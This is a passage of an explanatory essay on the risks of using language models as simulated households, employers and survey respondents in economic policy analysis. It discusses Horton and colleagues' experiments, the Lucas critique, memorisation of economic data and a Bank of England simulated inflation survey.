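# Risks of using language models as agents in economic policy simulation

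## How economic models represent people, and what a language model would replace

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, then trained further to follow instructions. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed using such models as stand-ins for people, and other economists and some policy institutions have since taken up the idea. A researcher describes a policy and a household, trader or taxpayer to the model, then asks what that household or person would do. A model prompted this way is called a simulated agent.

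Simulations appeal to governments because they can rarely test a tax or an interest rate on the public before adopting it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Economic Simulations with AI*, a research project that builds such simulations, starts from this limited ability to "test-drive" decisions. But the simulated public may differ from the real one in ways that change the advice. Simulated people may resemble one another too closely, behave like textbook economic agents, or give different answers when the wording changes. A government could then choose a policy that works better in the simulation than in the country.

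### The responses a forecast depends on

Every policy forecast includes a guess about how people such as borrowers, employers and shoppers will behave. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) describes central banks choosing interest rates based on projections of how the economy would respond. Four times a year, each participant in the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee projects output, unemployment and inflation, assuming the path of interest rates they think appropriate.

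Economists express such reactions in a few standard measures. A *treatment effect* is the difference an intervention makes. Researchers find it by comparing people who receive the intervention with people who do not:

treatment effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here Y is the outcome, such as spending, E means the average, and 1 and 0 stand for "with" and "without" the intervention. If people receive the intervention at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

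The *marginal propensity to consume* is the share of extra income that a household spends, or ΔC / ΔI, where ΔC is the change in spending and ΔI the change in income. Suppose a government sends $1,000 cheques to a random half of households, and over the next three months those households spend an average of $300 more than the other half. The treatment effect on spending is $300 and the marginal propensity to consume is 0.3.

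An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. For reported income z and a tax rate t, it is

elasticity = (Δz / z) / (Δ(1 − t) / (1 − t))

where 1 − t is the share of each extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps. Cutting a flat tax from 40 to 34 percent raises that share from 60 to 66 cents, a rise of 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25, someone who reported $100,000 before would now report $102,500, and the treasury would lose $5,150. With an elasticity of 1 the same person would report $110,000 and the loss would be $2,600. Income rises in both cases, so a simulation that gets only the direction right could still leave a finance ministry with a cost estimate wrong by half.

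### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that estimating these numbers from past data and carrying them forward fails when governments want to predict the effects of a new policy. People base their decisions partly on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, and therefore the decisions, so an equation that summarised behaviour under the old policy no longer holds.

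One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy new machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect investment by treating each change as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants firms to expect the credit to end, so that they buy sooner. A firm that buys while the credit lasts gets a discount on a machine that will cost other firms full price the next year. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, and returning after about five, would raise firms' desired capital roughly 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit. For a credit that comes often and never lasts, the ratio was about 7. He expected slower adjustment by firms to reduce the 4.5 somewhat, but treating the credit as permanent would still produce a large error.

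Lucas argued that the track record of the big forecasting models of his day provided no evidence about what a different policy would do, though he did not dispute that they forecast well a few quarters ahead. Kitagawa and Martinalli report the view that estimated responses remain sensible for modest interventions over short horizons, but that larger or longer interventions are still subject to his critique because people eventually notice that policymakers are behaving differently.

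### Four ways to represent the public

Macroeconomists responded by building models up from individual decisions, starting with what people want, what they can afford and what they expect. The simplest version uses a *representative agent*, one idealised household or firm that stands for all households or firms. It chooses how much to work, spend and save to make itself as well off as possible over time. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that even if every person in the group maximises their own well-being, this reduction is unjustified and its conclusions are "usually misleading and often wrong". Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, later proved that a representative agent with the same structure of preferences as the population exists only under strong restrictions on individual preferences.

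Modelling all households as one hides differences in how they spend. Suppose a quarter of households live from payday to payday and would spend $800 of a $1,000 government cheque, while the rest would spend $100. The average is $275, which a single household with a marginal propensity to consume of 0.275 would reproduce. But if the government sends cheques only to the households short of cash, the correct figure is 0.8, which the single household cannot capture.

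Some models include many households that differ in wealth and in the risks they face. Economists use them to study how those differences alter the effect of a policy. These models are difficult to solve because the modeller has to find each household's best decisions, the resulting distribution of wealth, and the prices at which markets clear, all consistent with one another. As Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) explain in *Economic World Model*, each further difference between households can make the problem harder to solve. In practice, this limits how varied the households can be.

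In an *agent-based model*, the modeller writes a rule for each household, firm or bank, such as how much to offer for a house given income and savings. A computer then simulates their interactions period after period, instead of searching for an economy-wide solution. Booms and crashes can arise from these interactions even if no one wrote them into the rules.

Policy institutions already use such models. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025), a survey by economists at five central banks published by the Bank of England, cites work from 24 central banks and seven other bodies, including the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The count is broad, because it credits a paper to an institution if even one author is affiliated there, and it includes most network models and system-wide stress tests of banks. Some central banks have used the models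 in policy work. Hungary's central bank has examined limits on mortgage lending using a housing model with one agent for each of the country's four million households. The Bank of England has used its own housing model, along with other evidence, to assess risks from landlords' mortgages. The Bank of Canada was the first central bank to give agent-based models a formal place in its modelling strategy. But the survey describes their use in setting interest rates as "not yet widespread".

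The rules are the weak point, because researchers have to write them, often with little data for setting the numbers in them, and tracing a surprising result back to the rule that caused it takes a great deal of work. Horton and colleagues put economists' distrust more sharply, saying that the researcher programs the agents and then reports what they do, and so acts as both judge and jury. Borsos and colleagues suggest that language models might one day make the agents' decisions in place of the rules.

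Surveys and experiments avoid invented behaviour by asking or observing real people, but they cost money, take time, and are hard to repeat whenever the policy question changes. Surveys record what people say they would do, which economists have long trusted less than what people do. Some experiments are impossible. For example, a central bank cannot set one interest rate for a random half of the population and another for the rest.

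### How a researcher makes a simulated agent

Horton and colleagues give a clear example, built on a survey question from 1986. The prompt begins with a *persona*, a description of the person the model should answer as. The persona states one of six political views, ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". The prompt then describes an economic situation in which a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price the morning after a snowstorm. The new price is $16, $20, $40 or $100, depending on the version. The prompt ends by asking the model to rate the increase on a four-point scale from very unfair to completely fair. Software sends the text to the model, here OpenAI's GPT-4, and records the reply.

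That reply is a random draw. For each next piece of text the model computes a score for every candidate, and the software picks candidate i with probability

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where z(i) is the candidate's score, the sum runs over all candidates j, and T is the *temperature*, a setting the researcher chooses. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they stand. Lower settings favour the likeliest answer. If "unfair" has a probability of 80 percent and "acceptable" 20 percent at temperature 1, then at 0.5 the odds become about 94 to 6, and close to zero the answer is practically always "unfair".

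The researcher then repeats the question and adds up the answers. Horton and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and collected 100 replies for each of the 24 combinations of political view and price, 2,400 in all. To speak for a population, a researcher must also weight each persona by its share of the public:

population average = Σ w(g) × m(g)

where w(g) is the share of people who fit persona g and m(g) is that persona's average answer. In the shovel example nobody knows the right weights. The original survey reports little about its respondents beyond the fact that they came from Toronto and Vancouver and were about evenly split between men and women.

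Repeating the same prompt also adds little variety. In about half of the combinations, all 100 replies were the same. Asking one persona 100 times is closer to asking one person 100 times than to asking 100 people, so most of the differences between simulated people have to come from the personas. Researchers can still measure a treatment effect easily by changing only the sentence about the price and comparing the averages.

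### Three kinds of substitution

Researchers put simulated agents to work in three different places, and the evidence that would justify each use differs.

A *synthetic respondent* replaces a person answering a survey. The answers are combined into percentages, such as the share of the public that expects prices to rise, which researchers can check directly against a poll of real people.

A simulated experimental subject replaces a participant in a laboratory or field study. The treatment effect is the result that matters, and a model that does well on surveys may not predict it correctly. It could match the percentages in a poll but mispredict how much a policy would change them. It could also get the percentages wrong by the same amount with and without the policy, and still get the difference right.

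In a macroeconomic model, a language model can replace the decision rule. Each simulated month, the prompt gives a household's wage, savings and prices, and the reply determines how much the household works and spends. The program adds up these decisions, computes new wages and prices, and writes them into the next month's prompts. *EconAgent* (2023) takes roughly this approach with 100 agents over 20 simulated years, while *LLM Economist* (2025) tests tax schedules on simulated taxpayers. This use is the hardest to check because a small bias in spending changes the next month's prices, which feed back through the prompts, and because, as Mi and colleagues point out, data following households, firms and markets through the same events are scarce.

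### Whether a simulated agent answers Lucas

The boldest argument for replacing hand-written rules with a language model is that it weakens the Lucas critique. A rule such as "spend 90 percent of income" can't take into account that a tax credit expires in December. If the prompt includes this information, a language model can use it even if no such credit has ever existed. Horton and colleagues therefore argue that simulated agents are less exposed to the critique than conventional agent-based models, because they can reason about a changed environment. *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) also cites the advantage of placing simulated agents in conditions that no historical data cover, but describes them as a complement to existing methods rather than a replacement.

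But a language model can take account of a policy without responding to it as people would. Any competent model will probably reply that a firm should buy before the credit runs out. In Lucas's example, the question was whether the effect was 4.5 or 7 times as large, and a plausible explanation in the reply is not evidence for either number. The model also learned from text that people wrote under past policies, so the patterns it picked up may depend on those policies as much as the old equations did.

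Testing does not easily settle the matter. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) points out that the usual measures of predictive accuracy cannot validate a forecast about a policy nobody adopts, because there is no outcome to compare it with. Horton and colleagues themselves accept that no statistical procedure can guarantee performance in a new setting without a correct causal model, and that results from simulated agents still need to be confirmed with real people.

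The prompt creates a further difficulty. Lucas held that outsiders can predict people's responses to a policy only when they and those people share a view of what the policy is and how long it will last. In a simulation, the researcher states that view in the prompt, and every simulated household receives it in full on the day the policy begins. Real households may hear about the policy months later, misunderstand it, or doubt that it will survive the next election.

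## Horton's proposal to use language models as simulated economic subjects

John Horton, an economist at MIT, wrote the first draft of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* alone in January 2023. It contained four experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3, which together cost about $50 to run. Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning later joined as co-authors. Their February 2026 version reruns the experiments on newer models, adds a new experiment, and responds to three years of criticism.

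Horton calls his simulated subject *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economic theory who always picks the option that best serves their goals. Theorists give *Homo economicus* a budget, preferences and information, and work out what such a person would do. Horton proposed putting all three in a prompt and letting a language model choose.

Horton and colleagues argue that a language model's choices can be evidence about people because the model learns to predict two kinds of text that reflect human behaviour. The first is ordinary writing, such as reviews, news stories and accounts of negotiations. They quote the Book of Proverbs on the buyer who criticises the goods and then boasts about the purchase, which is bargaining behaviour that economists formalised much later. The second is published social science, which contains theories of behaviour and experimental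 results. Since models learn from both kinds of text and will follow instructions like "You only care about fairness between players", they conclude that language models are "implicit computational models of humans".

Both routes are selective because journals choose which studies appear, people choose what to write about themselves, and AI companies choose what goes into the training data, often without disclosing it. Horton and colleagues accept this and say simulations should not count as unequivocal evidence about human behaviour.

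### What the simulated shoppers thought of the shovel

In the 1986 survey about the snow shovel, 82 percent of respondents called the price rise from $15 to $20 unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues scored GPT-4's 2,400 answers from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair) and fitted a regression to estimate how much each factor shifts the score.

As most people would guess, personas on the left judged the shop more harshly than those on the right, and bigger price increases got lower scores. But political view had a surprisingly large effect compared with price. A socialist persona scored the shop 1.44 points below a moderate one and a libertarian persona 0.86 points above, a gap of 2.3 points on a three-point scale. Raising the new price from $16 to $100 lowered the score by about half a point. Political view alone accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the answers, while price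 alone, fitted as a straight line, accounts for 4 percent.

The 1986 survey can't show whether people's views on shovel prices depend this much on their politics, because it offers only one price to compare and didn't record respondents' politics. In the first draft, only the moderate and libertarian agents accepted the $20 price. Horton noted that the simulated public would therefore object less often than the real one had, and suggested that inflation since 1986 had made a $20 shovel less objectionable. That may be right, but this kind of explanation can excuse almost any mismatch between simulated and real responses.

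GPT-4's personas were unanimous in about half of the combinations of political view and price. Real socialists or libertarians would be unlikely to agree so completely. Tests of synthetic survey samples have found a similar lack of variety. A finance ministry that wants to know how many voters on each side would accept a price cap needs the split within each group, and the simulation often shows none.

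### One sentence about the typical wage

The hiring experiment comes closer to an actual policy. A simulated employer must hire one of two dishwashers. One has a year of experience and asks for between $12 and $17 an hour, while the other has none and asks for $13. In half the cases, a minimum wage raises any request below $15 to $15. Horton and colleagues ran every case five times on each of 43 models. They did this in two versions, one of which told the employer that the typical wage for the job is $12.

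The minimum wage raised the average wage of the person hired by $1.31 without that sentence and by $1.98 with it. The effect on experience more than tripled, from about one extra month to about three.

An employer who always hires the experienced applicant, whatever the cost, would hire the same people under the minimum wage and pay $1.00 more on average. An employer who always hires the cheaper applicant, and uses experience only to break ties, would reject an experienced dishwasher asking for $14 when the other applicant asks for less. Under a $15 minimum wage, this employer would hire the experienced dishwasher, because both applicants would cost $15.

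| Employer | Rise in hired wage | Rise in years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the experienced applicant | $1.00 | 0 |
| 43 models, no typical wage stated | $1.31 | 0.08 |
| 43 models, typical wage of $12 stated | $1.98 | 0.27 |
| Always hires the cheaper applicant | $2.17 | 0.33 |

One sentence in the prompt shifted the simulated employers' choices most of the way from favouring experience to favouring low cost. Horton and colleagues suggest that when the prompt omits the going rate, a model may infer one from the wages applicants request. The minimum wage raises those requests, so it may also raise the wage the model treats as normal. A stated rate of $12 does not change with the requests, so $17 looks expensive by comparison. They add that human managers would probably infer a missing rate in the same way, so they treat the issue as a question of how far any experiment generalises.

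That is a fair reply, but Horton added the typical wage to the 2023 prompt because without it GPT-3 was "overly enamored of experience". He could recognise the problem partly because he had already run the experiment on real employers. With an untried policy, nobody would know which version of the prompt gave realistic results.

The real experiment took place in an online labour market, where Horton randomly assigned minimum wages to employers. Hiring fell only slightly, and employers shifted substantially towards more productive workers, judged by past earnings and experience. The simulation reproduces the direction of that shift. It was bound to produce a higher wage because nobody could be hired below $15, as the authors acknowledge. The prompt ended with "You must fill this role," so the simulation could not show whether a minimum wage reduces employment, which is what most arguments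 about minimum wages are about.

### Whether the model has already read the answer

The snow-shovel question is famous among economists, and its results appear in many books and papers. A model might therefore repeat the published finding (*memorisation*) instead of predicting how people would react, so a good match with human data is hard to interpret.

Horton and colleagues tested for recitation by rewording the prompt in three ways. They made ten versions by translating it into other languages and back into English, ten by varying the scenario, and ten that they called adversarial. The pattern held up well in the variations and the adversarial versions, with harsher judgements from the left and for higher prices. In the translated versions, political view and price together explained only 46 percent of the variation in the answers, down from 85 percent, and the liberal persona went from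 0.73 points harsher than the moderate to 0.12 points more lenient. Translation should not reverse the order of the two personas, so the results showed sensitivity to wording even where they showed no sign of recitation.

Rewording an experiment can rule out that a model is merely matching the original sentences to the original result, but the model may still have learned the general lesson, that people resent shops profiting from a storm, from the study itself or from the many texts that discuss it. The paper does not treat this second kind of learning as a fault. It compares the model to a student who has memorised what an equilibrium is and can find one in an unfamiliar game, as opposed to one who has memorised the answer to last year's exam. The comparison works for well-established findings, but it is harder to apply to a new policy, because someone still has to find out whether the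 model can apply the general lesson or has only memorised earlier results.

Experiments that swap the content of famous studies give mixed results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) used Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people agree with a group that is plainly wrong about the length of a line. When the prompt named the experiment and included an agreeable persona, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group in 46.2 percent of trials. The rate fell to 3.8 percent when Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, as one would expect if the model was recalling the textbook case. The same change lowered the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent, but that model never conformed when the prompt had no persona and did not name the experiment.

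A model that recognises a study does not necessarily reproduce its result, either. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models identified the trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return, in most runs, but both failed to reproduce how people play it. On a well-known story about whether a side effect counts as intentional, one model named the source every time and another in 5 percent of runs, yet both matched the human result almost perfectly. These checks covered only two studies and kept the structure and quantities of the originals. *Bias Cascade* (2026) fed a model's own judgement of a study's result back into the simulation and found that this did not significantly affect whether the effect appeared, while the choice of model and the wording of the prompt did. These findings suggest that memorisation does not explain all of the successes, and that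 a model's knowledge of the literature is not a good reason to expect it to reproduce a result.

### Memorised economic data

The problem is clearer for economic statistics. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for past figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. For 1990 to September 2023, its answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. For dates after its training cut-off, when its training text ends, the average error was 0.26 points.

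They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly growth would exceed 2.5 percent, as it does in about half of all quarters. The model was right for 97.6 percent of quarters before the pretend cut-off and 98.0 percent after it, so the instruction did not visibly limit the information it used. After its real training cut-off, it was right 40 percent of the time, though on few quarters. Removing names and dates did not reliably stop models from recognizing the source either. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the right quarter of 2018, from a transcript with the names, numbers, places and dates removed.

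In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found less complete recall in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. It gave fairly accurate figures for unemployment and inflation back to the Second World War but missed many of the quarterly swings in economic growth. Their tests also suggest that later figures influence its estimates for earlier dates, even when it is instructed not to use them.

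This rules out replaying past events, which would otherwise be the obvious way to validate a simulated public. Suppose a central bank simulates households in 2008, and their spending collapses when real spending did. The households may be realistic, or the model may be reproducing accounts of 2008 from its training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that outputs alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A poor match is no more informative, since the model may be imitating mistaken forecasts published at the time.

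They also show that a failed recall test proves little, because a different prompt might elicit an answer that the first one did not. That weakens a check in Horton's 2023 draft. He asked GPT-3 what share of people had picked the first option in four versions of a money-sharing experiment. It answered 59, 57, 43 and 16 percent, when the true figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52. The model evidently could not recite the results in reply to that question, but they may still have influenced its choices when it played the game.

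Economists can manage some of these problems. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out conditions for using these models in econometrics, argues that economists can control training data leakage through their choice of model and research design. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) assumes that masking and instructions fail to prevent the bias, and offers a way to diagnose it instead. Testing models on events after their training cut-off is the cleanest remedy, but recessions and tax reforms are too rare to provide many tests.

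### Personas built from theory

Researchers can make up for the shortage of new events by putting real people in invented situations. Manning and Horton (2025) did this with games in *General Social Agents*, and their results are the best evidence so far that simulated agents can predict behaviour that no text describes.

Manning and Horton start from the problem that a prompt can match human behavior in one setting and fail in another. In a game where one player divides $20 with another, the instruction "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" might match real offers perfectly, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. "You are self-interested but fair" could fit both cases. So they write personas based on an economic theory, fit them to human data from one game, and keep them only if they also predict play in a different game.

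Their main example is a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is the obvious start. Someone who expects the other player to do that asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on down. Each persona reasons a different number of steps ahead. The researchers choose the mixture of personas that brings the simulated answers closest to the human ones:

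minimise d(P, Σ w(k) × P(k))

Here P is the distribution of people's answers, P(k) is the distribution of answers from persona k, w(k) is that persona's share of the mixture, and d measures the distance between the two distributions. The shares add up to one.

The mixture of personas, fitted to fewer than 200 human answers, predicted play in four new games with 53 to 73 percent less error than GPT-4o without personas. Personas not based on theory, such as historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types, sometimes matched human play in one version of the game but did not predict it in others.

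For the larger test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random from a population of 883,320, nearly all of which were surely new to any model, and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the personas they had built months earlier assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the plain model did. The ratio was 1.38 against the standard game-theoretic prediction and 1.48 against an established model of limited reasoning.

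Memorisation is unlikely to explain this result. Because the games were a random sample, the result holds for the whole population of games they came from, but Manning and Horton acknowledge that it does not extend further. The games are short and involve small sums, unlike a household's decision about whether to take out a mortgage. To get the same assurance for taxes, a researcher would have to define a large family of tax policies, draw some at random and try them on real taxpayers, and a government that could do that would need the simulation much less.

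### If a ministry takes the output as evidence

Horton and colleagues defend the approach as a kind of theory, although it looks like data collection. An economist trying to explain why large firms pay more than small ones might simulate a job seeker choosing between two offers. If the agent repeatedly mentions the risk of layoffs, the economist has a mechanism to model or a variable to measure. A theorist's model can also mislead, and economists don't require it to be right before they consider it.

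The comparison with economic models holds for their purpose but is weaker for their contents. Liang (2025) writes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that economists value models because they uncover the mechanisms behind behaviour, which most machine-learning systems do not. A reader can remove an assumption from a conventional model and see which conclusions no longer hold. In a simulation, the prompt states a few assumptions, and the rest are spread across the language model's billions of parameters. When the effect on experience tripled in the hiring study, the authors could offer only a plausible explanation. They also caution that improving the fit with a persona does not show how people think.

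Treating the output as theory lowers the standard of proof, but it should also limit how the output is used. A labour ministry considering a $15 minimum wage could take from the hiring study the reasonable hypothesis that inexperienced applicants will lose out to experienced ones, and then check it against real hiring records. It should not treat the study's result, a wage gain of $1.98 with no jobs lost, as evidence of what the policy would do, because the prompt did not allow for job losses.

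The statistics would make this worse by making both estimates look precise. The 95 percent range runs from about $1.18 to $1.45 around the first estimate and from $1.88 to $2.09 around the second, and the two ranges do not overlap. These ranges measure only how closely the 43 models agree with one another, not how closely they match real employers, and models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes.

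Language models can also show effects that human studies did not find. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but where the human studies had found no significant effect, the models produced one in up to 83 percent of cases. If a ministry screened 100 ideas, of which 20 would work, and these two rates applied, about 16 of the good ideas and 66 of the bad ones would pass. An idea that passed would have about a 20 percent chance of working, the same as before the screening. This is close to a worst case, because the real rates vary by model and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a true effect. Hullman and colleagues conclude that resemblance to earlier human results cannot guarantee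 unbiased answers in a new study, and that statistical corrections can do so, under stated assumptions, only with human data from that study.

Two of the proposal's authors, Manning and Horton, disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the simulations. Horton also discloses that he is an economic adviser to Anthropic. They have published the code, so a sceptical ministry can rerun the hiring study for a few dollars, with or without the sentence about the typical wage.

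## The Bank of England economists' simulated inflation survey

Horton's simulated shoppers and employers made choices. Central banks also need to know what people believe about inflation, because those beliefs affect how much people spend and what wages they ask for. The reward for saving instead of spending depends on

expected real interest rate ≈ interest rate − expected inflation

If a savings account pays 4 percent, a household that expects 2 percent inflation will expect its savings to buy about 2 percent more in a year. A household that expects 6 percent inflation will expect them to buy about 2 percent less, so it has a reason to buy a new car now. Workers who expect higher prices also bargain for higher wages, and both reactions can push prices up further. Central banks therefore watch whether people expect inflation to return to its target, which is 2 percent in Britain. If long-run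 expectations stay well above the target, that is an argument for higher interest rates even when inflation is already falling.

The Bank of England tracks these beliefs with its quarterly Inflation Attitudes Survey, which usually has between 1,000 and 2,000 respondents. They choose from a list of ranges to say how much they think prices have changed over the past 12 months (their *perception* of inflation) and how much they expect them to change over the next year and further ahead (their *expectations*). In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), the Bank economists Nikoleta Anesti, Edward Hill and Andreas Joseph had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the survey in place of the public. Their June 2026 revision adds tests of models from other developers. Both versions are staff research and do not state Bank policy.

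### Building the simulated respondents

The prompt for each simulated respondent gives a real respondent's gender, age band, region, social class, work status, income, education and housing. It then lists recent price rises, averaged over the three months before the survey. For February 2023, these were 17 percent for food, 9.8 percent for restaurants and cafes, 88 percent for energy and 5 percent for everything else. The model then picks one of the survey's answer ranges. The order of the options can affect a language model's answer, so the economists shuffled the options separately for each respondent. They counted each range as its midpoint and "risen by more than 15%" as 15.5 percent.

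They chose the temperature by trying seven settings from 0 to 1.5 on the November 2022 survey, which had 2,111 respondents. For each setting they calculated

loss = ½ × |difference in means| + ½ × |difference in standard deviations|

where the standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread, and both differences are between simulated and real respondents. The loss fell from 1.56 at temperature 0 to 0.63 at 1.5. Above 1.5 the model often returned random text. The economists then tested the simulation on the February 2023 survey, which had 4,472 respondents.

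The economists deliberately chose an old model, GPT-3.5, whose training text ends in September 2021. UK inflation had averaged 2.6 percent from 1989 until then but was 9.2 percent in February 2023, so memorisation cannot explain a match with real survey answers. When the economists checked the cut-off by asking about later events, the model declined to give the February 2023 inflation rate and dated the start of Russia's "special military operation" in Ukraine to 2014.

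This makes the test fair, but part of it was easy. Weighting the four price rises in the prompt by their shares of household spending gives 9.9 percent, so a model could get close to the official rate by taking a weighted average, without simulating how households think. When the economists removed the price rises from the prompt, the average answer at temperature 1.5 fell from 9.4 percent to 2.7 percent. The simulation therefore tests whether a model turns price news into beliefs as people do, but not whether it could have predicted the surge.

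### A close average, and what lies beneath it

At temperature 1.5, simulated respondents put inflation over the past year at 9.4 percent on average, compared with 8.6 percent for real respondents. The spread of answers was almost identical, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 4.9.

Some of that spread came from implausible answers. Raising the temperature produced a group of simulated respondents who reported falling prices right after reading that energy had gone up 88 percent. If the extra randomness had only moved answers into neighbouring ranges, many would have landed between 0 and 5 percent, but few did. Anesti and colleagues suggest that some high answers may have flipped sign. When the prompt contained ordinary inflation figures, a higher temperature only moved answers into neighbouring ranges. A simulation can score well on the mean and standard deviation and still contain this kind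 of error.

The match was also worse for expectations. Real respondents expected 5.1 percent inflation over the next year and simulated ones 6.1 percent, while actual inflation a year later was 3.8 percent. At five years, real respondents expected 3.9 percent on average and simulated ones 5.4 percent, and the simulated answers were about half as spread out. A rate-setter relying on the simulation would have concluded that the public expected high inflation to last, and might have kept interest rates higher than the real survey warranted.

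The economists used temperature 0 to compare social groups, because agreement with individual respondents was more stable at that setting. The table shows the percentage-point difference between groups in the past inflation they reported, with other traits held constant. The last column shows the difference in the inflation these groups actually faced, estimated from official statistics.

| Groups compared | Real respondents | Simulated respondents | Official estimate |
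|---|---|---|---|
| Income above £45,000 vs below £10,000 | −0.30 | −0.74 | −0.68 |
| Mortgage holders vs council tenants | −0.10 | −1.26 | −1.54 |
| Upper-middle vs working class | −0.75 | −0.80 | −0.62 |
| Aged 55–64 vs 16–24 | +5.02 | −0.43 | −0.58 |

The simulation gets the direction right for differences by income, housing and class. Poorer households faced higher inflation because they spend more of their budgets on food and energy, and the simulated answers reflect this. But the simulation misses the largest difference in the real survey, which is by age. People aged 55 to 64 reported inflation five percentage points higher than the youngest group did, while simulated people of that age reported slightly lower inflation than the simulated youngest group. Anesti and colleagues think memories of past inflation may explain the real pattern. Just stating that a persona was aged 55 to 64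 apparently did not lead the model to answer like someone who had lived through the 1970s. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) sets up a more direct test of this idea, in which simulated professional forecasters see identical data but began their careers in different inflation eras.

No single temperature worked for every measure. A temperature of 1.5 gave the best national average but reversed the income pattern, with every other income group reporting higher inflation than the poorest.

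The simulated answers had almost no correlation with those of the individuals they were meant to copy. At temperature 0, the correlation ranged from 0.03 for past inflation to 0.07 for expectations five years ahead (1 would be perfect agreement). Even at 0.07, the simulated answers account for about half a percent of the variation in the real ones. At temperature 1.5, the correlation for past inflation was slightly negative. The economists point out that the prompts contain very little about each person, and that an average can be accurate even when the individual answers are not.

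Demographics also explained more of the variation in the simulated answers than in real people's. For inflation a year ahead, the traits in the persona explained 14 percent of the variation in simulated answers at temperature 0, but only 3 percent among real respondents. The simulation therefore overstates how closely people's expectations are tied to their income, class and housing.

### Which prices drove the answers

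Anesti and colleagues used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, to find out how much each price rise contributed. They treated the pieces of information in the prompt as the players and the average answer as the winnings.

Suppose there are only two pieces of information, food and energy inflation. With both set to zero, the average answer is 0 percent. With food inflation alone it is 6, with energy inflation alone it is 2, and with both it is 11. Food adds 6 points if it comes first, but 9 if it comes after energy (11 − 2). The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

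food = ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (11 − 2) = 7.5

energy = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (11 − 6) = 3.5

The two values add up to 11, so the method divides the whole answer between food and energy. Changing one input at a time would have attributed 6 points to food and 2 to energy, leaving 3 unexplained. Those 3 points arise because the combined effect of the two price rises is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

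The economists combined food with restaurants, which left three inputs, so the method averages over six possible orders. The table below shows the results for February 2023 at temperature 0. The middle column shows what each input contributes to inflation when weighted by its share of household spending.

| Input | Weighted by spending | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 2.4 | 6.2 |
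| Energy | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Food dominates the simulated answers, although energy and the rest of the basket each contributed more to actual inflation. People also give food too much weight, probably because they buy it every week, but the simulation exaggerates this bias. An extra percentage point of food and restaurant inflation raised the simulated average by 0.68 points, four times what the category's share of spending implies. Between 2002 and 2021, the same increase raised the average in the real survey by about 0.31 points. Those years were calmer, and people may react more strongly during a surge, but the simulation's reaction is more than twice as large.

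The economists also varied inflation in one spending category at a time, and the simulated answers responded in ways that no theory of inflation would predict. When inflation in "everything else" rose from 0 to 2 percent, the answers hardly moved, even though this category makes up 79 percent of spending and its inflation had averaged 1.7 percent before the surge. Above 2 percent, the answers followed it almost exactly. When food inflation was already very high, a further increase did not always raise perceived inflation. The economists conclude that the model does not combine individual price changes into overall inflation in a consistent way. A central bank that simulated a modest rise in rents or clothing prices might therefore see no reaction and have no way of knowing that a quirk of the model was the cause.

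### Matching households or matching the statistics

The gap between mortgage holders and council tenants shows a problem that better prompts may not solve. Real respondents in the two groups gave nearly the same answers, although official statistics show that tenants faced inflation about 1.5 percentage points higher. The simulated gap was 1.3 points, which is close to the official gap but far from what people believed. Whether that counts as success depends on the research question.

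Anesti and colleagues advise choosing the benchmark by the purpose of the analysis. A ministry deciding which households need help with living costs wants to know the inflation those households actually face, while a central bank predicting spending and wage demands wants to know what households believe about inflation, including their mistaken beliefs. The researchers would accept errors about particular groups if only the national figure matters. For decisions that affect those groups, they would accept such errors only if they can be corrected.

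The case for matching households seems stronger for a survey of beliefs. The statistics office already publishes the inflation rate, and the Bank pays for a survey because people's views differ from that rate. A simulated respondent who is better informed than the public removes the information the survey was meant to collect.

### Giving the agents more to go on

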